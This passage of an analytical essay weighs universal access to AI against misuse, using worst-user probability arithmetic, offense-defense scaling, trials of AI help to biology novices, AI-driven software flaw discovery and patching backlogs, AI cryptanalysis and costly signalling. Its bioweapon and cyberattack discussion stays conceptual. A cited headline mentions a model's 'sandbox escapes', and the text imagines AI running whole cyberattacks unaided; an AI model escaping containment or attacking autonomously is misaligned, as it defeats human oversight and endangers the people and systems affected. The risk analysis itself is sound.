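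A quiet century is also weak evidence about rare events. If every decade carried a 5% chance of producing a black ball, the chance of getting through ten decades without one would still be about 60%. If a weapon is cheap, easy and devastating, universal access to it would be a catastrophe almost by definition. The dispute is about whether any such weapon is possible and whether an affordable defence would arrive soon enough, and both questions have to be answered separately for each technology.

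### The arithmetic of the worst user

Suppose *N* people have access to a dangerous application, and each independently has a probability *p* of using it to attempt a catastrophe over some period. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that everyone refrains is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The table below sets *p* at one in a million. The last column adds a defence that stops 99% of attempts, which has the same effect as making each person a hundred times less dangerous.

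| Users | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance that at least one gets past the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

The risk is fairly low with a thousand users and no defence, or with a million users and a defence. With 100 million users and the same defence, the risk is back to 63%. Defences have to improve in proportion to the number of users to keep the risk constant. With a billion users, holding the risk at 1% would take a defence that stopped 99.999% of attempts.

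The risk also adds up over time. If the 1% in the table is for a single year and nothing changes, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is about 40%.

Bostrom makes the same argument in words. A large enough population will include some people who would do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge or curiosity. The formula shows how much the risk depends on how rare these people are. If *p* is one in a billion, a million undefended users produce a risk of only 0.1%. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for any weapon like this, because a million people have never had access to one.

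### What the formula leaves out

Real attackers influence each other. Bostrom notes that once someone had destroyed a city with an easy nuke, everyone would have the idea in mind, so one attack could inspire more. A war or a violent ideology could also make many people dangerous at the same time. Suppose that nobody is tempted in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth each of a million users has a one in 100,000 chance of attacking. The average is still one attempt a year, but the chance of any attempt in a given year falls from 63% to about 10%. The bad year has about ten attempts, which are more likely to overwhelm the emergency services.

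Defences can also fail together. If 99% of attempts fail because every supplier uses the same screening software, someone who finds a way around it can tell others, and the 99% figure no longer holds.

The probability *p* is also unlikely to stay fixed as access spreads. The first thousand users might be scientists vetted by their employer, and the next million might be anybody. But people who badly want to do harm will go to more trouble to get access, so they may be overrepresented among early users. Making the application easier to use also raises *p*, because some people who would never spend a year on an attack might spend an afternoon on one.

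A defence's overall success rate hides differences in skill among attackers. If 99 of 100 attempts come from unskilled people and one comes from a trained microbiologist, a defence could score 99% by stopping every unskilled person, yet fail to stop the one person likely to succeed.

These complications change the numbers a good deal, but the basic problem remains. When one misuse can be catastrophic, the outcome depends on the most dangerous user rather than the average one. With most everyday technologies, by contrast, a few bad users do limited harm, and the benefits to everyone else easily outweigh it.

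### Whether defence can keep up

Universal access gives defenders the application too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that when both sides invest more, in some kinds of conflict the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender look for them independently. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the attacker has on average *A*(10 − *D*)/10 usable ones. When each side finds two, the attacker has 1.6. This rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten.

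Ground invasions follow a similar pattern. Invaders can go round a wall that covers half a border, so it is nearly useless, and extending it along the whole border makes it much more than twice as good. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have been better off in 1940 if it and Germany had both spent twice as much, since cost was one reason France's fortifications didn't extend along the Belgian frontier.

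Four conditions are enough to produce this pattern:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence of a ship probably breaks the second condition, because more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. If every interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping a missile, ten missiles against ten interceptors leave one missile on average, and 100 against 100 leave ten. The defender can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

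Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, and their models have only one attacker. Gaps are more dangerous when there are many attackers, so if millions of people have the application, finding most of the flaws gives the defender little protection. Suppose a system has ten flaws, the defender has found nine, and each attacker finds one of the ten at random. A single attacker has a 10% chance of finding the flaw that the defender missed. Among 50 independent attackers, the chance that at least one finds it is over 99%.

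Biology seems to fit the conditions badly. A vaccine doesn't fully protect everyone who takes it, many people won't take it, and it usually works against only one disease or a few. Protecting every point would mean having a defence ready against every pathogen an attacker might choose. Better ventilation and air filters come closer to meeting the conditions, because they remove airborne germs of any kind, but installing them in most of the world's buildings would take decades.

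Better AI may not fix this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase that advantage.

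Even where the later, defensive part of the pattern exists, defenders have to invest to reach it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result assumes companies will make that investment. Attackers win if everyone can use an application but only the attackers do.

### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

A published paper or a model's explanation may be enough for an attacker, even without a finished tool. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing research with harmful uses will help attackers or defenders more.

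Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but unable to make it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. An AI system that explains research to beginners would extend this zone to less skilled people, who couldn't have followed the original paper but could now act on it.

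The same questions apply to defenders, along with some others. Does publication lead more people to work on a solution? Is there a good solution? How much does it cost to get that solution to everyone who needs it?

Software does well on these questions. Programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and computers can install it automatically. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Short of giving up master keys, owners had no simple and fully effective remedy, and they would have had to change the locks building by building.

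Research on making pathogens can be worse still, since scientists can't always produce a vaccine. There is still none for HIV. Nuclear research is an extreme case because what helps an attacker barely helps a defender. If scientists had published research on enriching uranium in the 1960s, it would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping them build bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the spread of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, as it did between the superpowers. Deterrence would not work with a million anonymous owners.

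Scientists sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to ignore this argument and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Their question is close to the universal-access test, but it applies to the people who release knowledge rather than those who use it.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research worsens security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out benefits such as economic growth and better medicine, so the conclusion alone can't settle whether to publish. They also leave out military instability, which the test includes.

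### What the trials in biology found

Whether AI is bringing biology closer to anything like easy nukes depends partly on how much it helps untrained people. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model that can answer an expert's questions may not be as helpful to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

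Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a fully equipped laboratory. Active Site, the research group that ran the trial, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

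The participants received goals and safety training, but nobody showed them how to do the work. Staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The trial tested the models without safety classifiers, the filters that AI companies use to block dangerous answers.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference too small to be meaningful. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

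Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

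The result does not prove that AI is harmless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

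The real task is harder than the trial in other ways. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, not as one project. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the virus in the trial was simpler to make than influenza and couldn't replicate by itself.

AI makes more difference when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people without a scientific background and 47 with scientific and programming experience attempted biology questions and computing tasks. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, reports accuracy of 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a large improvement on a low score, and the trial involved no laboratory work.

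### Why the beginners failed

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that the tacit knowledge needed for laboratory work only partly explains Active Site's result. This is the same kind of know-how that made later nuclear locks hard to share. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

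The reanalysis focused on a task that began with planning on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have planned correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. That made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used a plan that could work, which raises the success rate among people with a workable plan to 41%. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models.

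Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find a larger effect. That is reasonable, but their study reanalyses the old trial and doesn't test newer models with new beginners. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so hands-on skill was also an obstacle.

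Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. They draw on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their co-authors. Active Site's trial gives them some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult. But the much lower completion rates elsewhere suggest that some barriers remain substantial.

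### Materials, skill and intent

To cause a catastrophe, an attacker must have the intent, the skill and the materials. Suppose that one person in 100,000 has the intent, one in 100 of those has the skill, and one in ten of those can get the materials. Then one person in 100 million is a real threat, and the chance that a million users include such a person is about 1%.

These figures are invented, but they show what a change in skill would do. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is that AI made people about 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a plausible upper limit of 2.35 times. That would raise the 1% to 1.3%, or to about 2.3% at the upper limit. A future model that made people ten times as likely to have the skill would raise it to nearly 10%.

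Forecasters expect a weaker link between skill and disaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Presumably they thought many people would lack the materials or intent. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, also stresses that AI biosecurity test results are far from an estimate of real-world risk.

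The rarity of people who intend mass harm offers only limited protection. Both al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Groups like these can also recruit people who already have the skills, so the calculation is wrong to treat the three requirements as independent.

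The first people AI makes more dangerous may be trained biologists rather than beginners. They can recognise bad advice and know what to ask next, which puts them well inside the Goldilocks zone. In September 2026 Anthropic described five worrying cases of people using its Claude model for biology, all of which involved scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). A trial of beginners can't show how much AI helps trained scientists.

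Materials are probably the most promising place to intervene, because governments can control them without knowing who has bad intentions or which model they are using. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need to buy their own machines. In the example above, if such controls cut the share of would-be attackers who could get materials from one in ten to one in 1,000, the risk would fall to about 0.1%, even after AI had made the skill ten times as common.

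An AI application built to guide anyone through making a mass-casualty weapon would still fail the test, because some people will get past the controls and the number of users can keep growing. The evidence suggests that general-purpose models gave beginners modest help in mid-2025, and they probably give more now. Some people conclude that only a few should have access to the most capable models, but concentrating access creates its own dangers. Controls on materials protect people regardless of who has the models.

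## AI that finds software flaws

An attacker needs little more than a computer, so controlling materials can't protect software. But software has an advantage over biology, because once programmers repair a flaw, no number of attackers can use it against an updated computer. An AI application that finds flaws could therefore pass the test even if some of its users are dangerous, as long as defenders repair the flaws in time. This kind of application is also the test's best-documented case, because people used AI to find a very large number of flaws in 2026.

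### How one search serves both sides

Suppose a hospital's booking website expects names of up to 100 characters, but the programmer forgot to add a length check. Someone who enters 5,000 characters may be able to take control of the computer by overwriting other parts of its memory. An AI system can find the mistake by reading the code, working out which inputs the programmer overlooked and trying them. The search is the same whether the hospital or a thief runs it.

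Once both have found the flaw, the thief has to turn it into a reliable way in. The hospital's software supplier has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and send it to every customer, and each customer has to install it.

Suppose both sides find the flaw on day 0, the attack takes 3 days to build and the repair takes 30 days to write and install. The hospital is then exposed for 27 days. If the repair takes only 2 days, the hospital is never exposed. In general, if the attack takes *A* days and the repair takes *R* days, the exposure in days is

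max(0, *R* − *A*).

If both sides can search faster, the exposure stays at 27 days, because it depends on how quickly each side acts on the result. If AI also cuts the time needed to build the attack from 3 days to 1, and the defender still takes 30, the exposure grows to 29 days. But the defender has more time to save than the attacker, so if AI made both jobs ten times faster, the exposure would shrink from 27 days to 2.7.

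Real customers don't all install a repair on the same day. Suppose a million computers run the program, and every ten days half of those still without the repair get it. On day 30, 125,000 are still exposed, and on day 60 about 16,000 are. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they rob can search for the computers that are still exposed.

A repair can also reveal a flaw to attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program. A flaw that attackers exploit before the program's maker knows about it is called a zero-day, and one that the maker has already repaired and made public is called an n-day. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google's researchers found the rise in exploitation in 2026 was driven by attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, rather than by a surge in new zero-days. The researchers think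 attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse repairs than to discover new flaws.

In one of Google's examples, an AI agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software by itself. Within four days of the flaw's announcement, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and within a week five more were. A customer who took 30 days to install the fix would have been exposed for 26 days, even if no attacker had known about the flaw beforehand. Well-intentioned searches for flaws can therefore make customers who are slow to install fixes less safe for a while. If everyone has access to such AI, searching is still better than not searching, because somebody else would probably find the flaw and not announce it.

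### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said was too good at finding software flaws for general release. Instead the company started Project Glasswing, a form of staged access that lets selected companies and open-source projects use the model to find flaws in important software.

It probably did not give defenders much of a lead. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), points out that other models are also good at finding flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, was comparable. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The institute's comparison is probably the stronger evidence, because a flaw is easier to find when the searcher knows it exists. Schneier also suspects that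 Anthropic was presenting a limit it had to impose anyway as a virtue, because Mythos was very expensive to run and the company didn't seem to have the resources to offer it to everyone.

OpenAI later took a similar approach. In September it prepared to release its Astra model widely but at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In October Anthropic reorganised its restricted programmes into three levels of access, hoping to reach more defenders (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*). A month later it released Mythos 5.2, which Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) describes as better at finding flaws.

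The companies don't expect to keep such abilities from attackers for long. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned organisations that they had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

### Counting the flaws

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares this with another tracker's count of 97,664 the next morning, up from 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In September, experts were projecting only 96,000 for the full year. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of what the company is seeing.

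The number of reported flaws doesn't show whether software became more or less safe. A flaw enters the count when somebody reports it, though it may have been in the program for years. The count can rise because people are looking harder, because there is more software or because the software is worse. If programmers promptly fixed every reported flaw, a record year for reports would leave computers safer.

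VulnCheck also found that about 1.4% of recorded flaws are known to have been exploited, a share that has stayed steady. At that share, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. The 1.4% figure may be too low, because spies try to hide their break-ins and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

Google's count of exploited flaws is much smaller, presumably because Google defines them more narrowly, but it is also rising. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Neither count measures damage, and one flaw that lets criminals shut down hospitals matters more than hundreds that affect a few old routers.

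The evidence on flaws found by AI is mildly encouraging. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited about 1% of these flaws as of July 2026. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that, at least for now, AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack.

### Counting the repairs

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported that month. This shows that a rich company can repair its own products very quickly, but the number of repairs doesn't measure how many flaws remain or how many customers installed the updates. The count is also misleading because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, as Wilson (2026) explains in *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little*.

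The figures for open-source software look much worse. Anyone can read its code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in this software. VulnCheck compared the ledger with Anthropic's totals twice, first in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and then in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

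| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws and marked only 15 more as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the same total of 217 fixes. Maintainers, the people responsible for the software, had been sent another 4,866 flaws that were not marked as fixed, so only about 4% of the flaws sent to them were. If Anthropic can send reports much faster than maintainers can deal with them, an AI that is better at finding flaws will mostly add to the backlog.

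Most of the 37,966 candidates in the first row of the table are the model's own unconfirmed findings. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and judged 6,009 of them (94.2%) valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The rate could be lower for the rest if reviewers started with the most promising ones. Maintainers can also be stricter than outside reviewers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. They may have agreed that some of the 19 described mistakes in the code, but not that an attacker could use them.

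The 217 fixes are probably a serious undercount of the flaws repaired with Mythos's help. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Mozilla alone used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and fixed them, more than the ledger's total for all projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had confirmed repairs for 629 findings in open-source software. Some of the increase may be earlier repairs that were recorded late.

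These figures suggest that flaws are fixed quickly when the organisation that finds them also owns the code and can pay programmers to fix them, and slowly when a company sends thousands of reports to volunteers. A funder who wants this application to be stabilising may therefore do more good by paying for repairs than for better flaw-finding AI.

Some organisations are already speeding up. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates because AI was finding so many flaws, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). On that cycle, a finished repair that has to wait for the next scheduled update waits one week on average. Anthropic also plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. A deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, but if Anthropic published a flaw on day 30 and users didn't install the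 repair until day 60, an attacker who needed 3 days to work out how to exploit the flaw would have 27 days to use it.

### Old software and new software

The transition may look very different from the end state. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws. Each month its owners find and repair 10% of the remaining flaws, and their new code adds 5. The program has about 320 flaws after a year and about 70 after three years, and the number eventually settles near 50. If the owners also use the finder on new code before releasing it, and so add only one flaw a month, the number settles near 10.

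Checking code before release reduces the number of flaws that ship and gives the defender a head start. Attackers haven't seen the new code yet, so even a repair that takes 30 days can be finished before they can start looking for the flaw.

An abandoned program, or a machine that can't be updated, keeps all 1,000 flaws while attackers' tools improve. Owners of these systems could be worse off until they replace them, even while people with new phones and browsers become much safer. So whether the application passes the test depends partly on how quickly people replace old systems, which has little to do with AI.

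Schneier expects much the same sequence. He thinks the near future will be more dangerous because many systems can't be repaired, owners neglect many others, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. In the long run he expects defenders to gain the advantage, because AI will find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software and will write more secure code. He is much less optimistic about loopholes in tax law, which governments can take years to close. His forecast for software is plausible where people maintain it, and Firefox offers some early support. The forecast also depends on AI removing flaws at least as fast as it adds them while it writes more of the world's code.

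### The cost of defending everything

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, gives reasons to doubt that defenders will win. Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far, but the report gives more space to how this could change. It does so because the change would be very destabilising, not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger.

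The first reason is cost. Ordinary security software is cheap to run once written, so a defender can use it everywhere. Advanced AI models cost money each time they run, and they often do better when they run for longer. Suppose the best model can search one component of a bank's software thoroughly for £1,000, and the bank has 10,000 components. Searching them all would cost the bank £10 million, while an attacker can search 50 of them for £50,000. If one component in 100 has a usable flaw, the attacker has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

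Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020, so the bank might pay only £1 million for the same search a year later. But by then the attacker could use a newer model that finds flaws the bank's search missed. Withers thinks complex software contains so many flaws that more powerful models will keep finding more for the foreseeable future. If so, the earlier example with 1,000 flaws is too optimistic, because each better model would find flaws that nobody had counted.

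Defenders can share the cost of searching for flaws. A thousand banks may use the same operating system and browser, and one thorough search of each helps all of them. Each bank can also start with the components that strangers can reach over the internet. Cost is a bigger problem for software that an organisation wrote for itself, because nobody else has a reason to pay for checking it.

Withers also worries that AI could carry out whole cyberattacks without human help. The final stage of an attack is fast, but skilled people may need months to prepare for it. Withers thinks this helps explain why Russian cyberattacks played only a modest part in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, since it is hard to have a suitable break-in ready on the day it is needed. If AI cut the preparation to hours, a government could plan to disable an enemy's power grid and communications just as its own troops crossed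 the border.

This danger would remain if everyone had access. As with the submarine tracker, if both sides have an automated attacker, each has a reason to strike first, because a country that has lost its communications may be less able to hit back. If both sides also automate their responses, the fighting could move too fast for leaders to stop it. This conclusion applies to the automated attacker rather than the flaw finder, although both use much the same capabilities. In 2025 Withers saw only early signs that AI could run a sophisticated attack from start to finish. Since then, the agent that found the BeyondTrust flaw has done one part of that work, finding the flaw, by itself.

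Unreliable AI is also more of a problem for defenders than for attackers. If a criminal's tool fails nine times out of ten, the criminal can try another target. A hospital can't accept an automatic repair that shuts down its patient records one time in ten, so it needs people to check the repairs, which takes time.

### Proving that software is safe

Withers leaves open the possibility that people will fundamentally change how they write software. Formal verification, the method of proving code correct that Buterin favours, would be such a change. Defenders who only search for flaws have to keep pace with attackers who are also searching, but if defenders can prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, attackers can't find one.

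A common mistake is to add two numbers without checking that the program can store the sum. Many programs store whole numbers only up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose such a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part still to be searched. It finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the total. This works in every test on a list of ordinary length. But if both positions are above 1.1 billion, their sum exceeds the maximum, and the program may crash or read from the wrong part of memory.

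A tester would have to think of trying a list with more than a billion entries. A programmer using formal verification would instead ask a tool to prove that no result ever exceeds *M*. The proof would fail at the addition, which shows the programmer where the problem is. The programmer could then calculate the middle as

*low* + (*high* − *low*)/2.

Because *low* is never greater than *high*, this result is never greater than *high*, which is never greater than *M*. The calculation is therefore safe for every possible list, including untested ones.

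Proofs also suit Buterin's wish for defences that don't depend on a central authority. A hospital can check a proof itself by running a small program that accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier or the AI that wrote the proof.

The main obstacle has been cost, because proving things about a large program takes specialists a long time. Old software is especially difficult because nobody wrote it with proofs in mind. AI that writes code and proofs together should make this much cheaper for new software, but it will help less with the old systems that are most exposed during the transition.

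Even in new software, a proof covers only what the programmer thought to require, which may not include keeping one patient's records hidden from another. A thief who tricks a nurse into revealing a password can log in even if the program is correct. And proving that a program uses an encryption method correctly doesn't show that the method itself is hard to break.

### When the mathematics is the flaw

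Most cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and seem very hard to solve. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, for example, but working out which primes produced the result is hard. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, benwr (2026) explains that practically none of these problems has been proven hard. People trust them because nobody has found an easy solution yet.

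Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and described them as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

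The statement doesn't identify the vulnerable methods. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used families of methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this advice and a National Security Agency (NSA) warning to speed up the move to post-quantum methods.

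Fixing such a weakness takes more than correcting a line of code. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old method, replace it and make sure they can still communicate with everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their replacements to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Both companies are rich and expert and knew about the problem before almost anyone else, so a hospital or a water company will probably take longer.

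Replacing encryption before attackers can break it doesn't protect messages they have copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Suppose a hospital sends a patient's record in 2027 that should stay private for 30 years. The hospital replaces its encryption in 2029, and an adversary learns to break the old method in 2031. If the adversary copied the message in 2027, it can then read the record 26 years too early. In the software example, a repair made two years before the attack would have prevented any exposure.

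An AI application for breaking encryption therefore does lasting harm when everyone has access to it, even if new messages are eventually as safe as before. The extent of the harm depends on how much encrypted data adversaries have already copied and how long that data stays sensitive.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports caution about publishing dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the search for such weaknesses (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people can trust an encryption method only if experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument in their statement, want to continue their own research.

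The argument is strong if others are close behind. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could. The argument would be weaker if the leading companies were many years ahead, because their research could make the danger arrive sooner, especially if somebody stole the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret.

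Finding a weakness early can prevent it from causing harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos to significantly weaken HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Because HAWK was only a candidate for the post-quantum era, no system in everyday use was affected, and designers could still choose another method.

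The same case shows that a method isn't safe just because it is new. At the end of November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical structures behind post-quantum encryption, though Goldwasser says it would take astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today. Experts disagree about how far AI cryptanalysis will go. In *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (2026), Schneier is more optimistic than the cryptographer Matthew Green because cryptographers tend to build in large safety margins. For example, if breaking a method takes 2¹²⁸ steps, an attack a million times faster still takes about 2¹⁰⁸, far too many for any computer. Such a margin offers little protection if a discovery makes the underlying problem easy.

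Nobody knows which encryption methods will last, so it helps to build systems whose owners can quickly replace one method with another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats this ability as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one method. The ability could cut the next replacement from years to weeks, but makers have to design it into their products. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Buyers who ignore this warning may have to throw the equipment away.

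## Institutions that rely on effort being costly

An AI application can also destabilise an institution that nobody is attacking. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld received about five times as many stories as usual, because people had begun writing them with AI, and it temporarily stopped accepting submissions. Most of the senders presumably just wanted to get published. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) use this example to warn courts, which can't add judges as easily as a magazine can hire editors.

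Many institutions can consider everyone who applies only because applying is hard work. They also learn something from that work, since people seldom spend a week on an application they expect to fail. Similarly, officials running a public consultation may take a long, careful letter as evidence that the writer cares about the subject. If everyone has AI that does the writing, institutions get more submissions and learn less from each one.

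### How a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in 1973, using education as the main example. Suppose passing some filter is worth 10 units to any applicant, and preparing a good enough application takes time and effort worth 4 units to an able applicant and 14 to a less able one. The able applicant gains 6 by applying and the less able one would lose 4, so only the able apply. Economists call such an application a costly signal.

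Now suppose AI cuts both costs to 1, so that everyone gains 9 by applying. In a pool of 1,000 people, 200 of them able, the institution used to get 200 applications, all from able people. It now gets 1,000, and only one in five comes from an able person, the same share it would expect from picking names at random.

The institution can solve this by asking for more work only if the two groups' costs still differ. If AI halved the costs to 2 and 7, everyone would apply, but the institution could bring the costs back to 4 and 14 by demanding twice as much work. If AI instead cut both costs to 1, no amount of extra work would separate the groups. Five times the work would cost everyone 5, so they would all still apply, and 11 times the work would cost everyone 11, so nobody would.

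AI won't necessarily make the costs equal. The economist Bo Cowgill, in an interview about *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, expects AI to weaken signals of skill under some conditions and strengthen them under others. In the example, the filter would still work if AI cut the costs to 1 and 11. This could happen where using AI well takes the same skills as the job.

### Job applications

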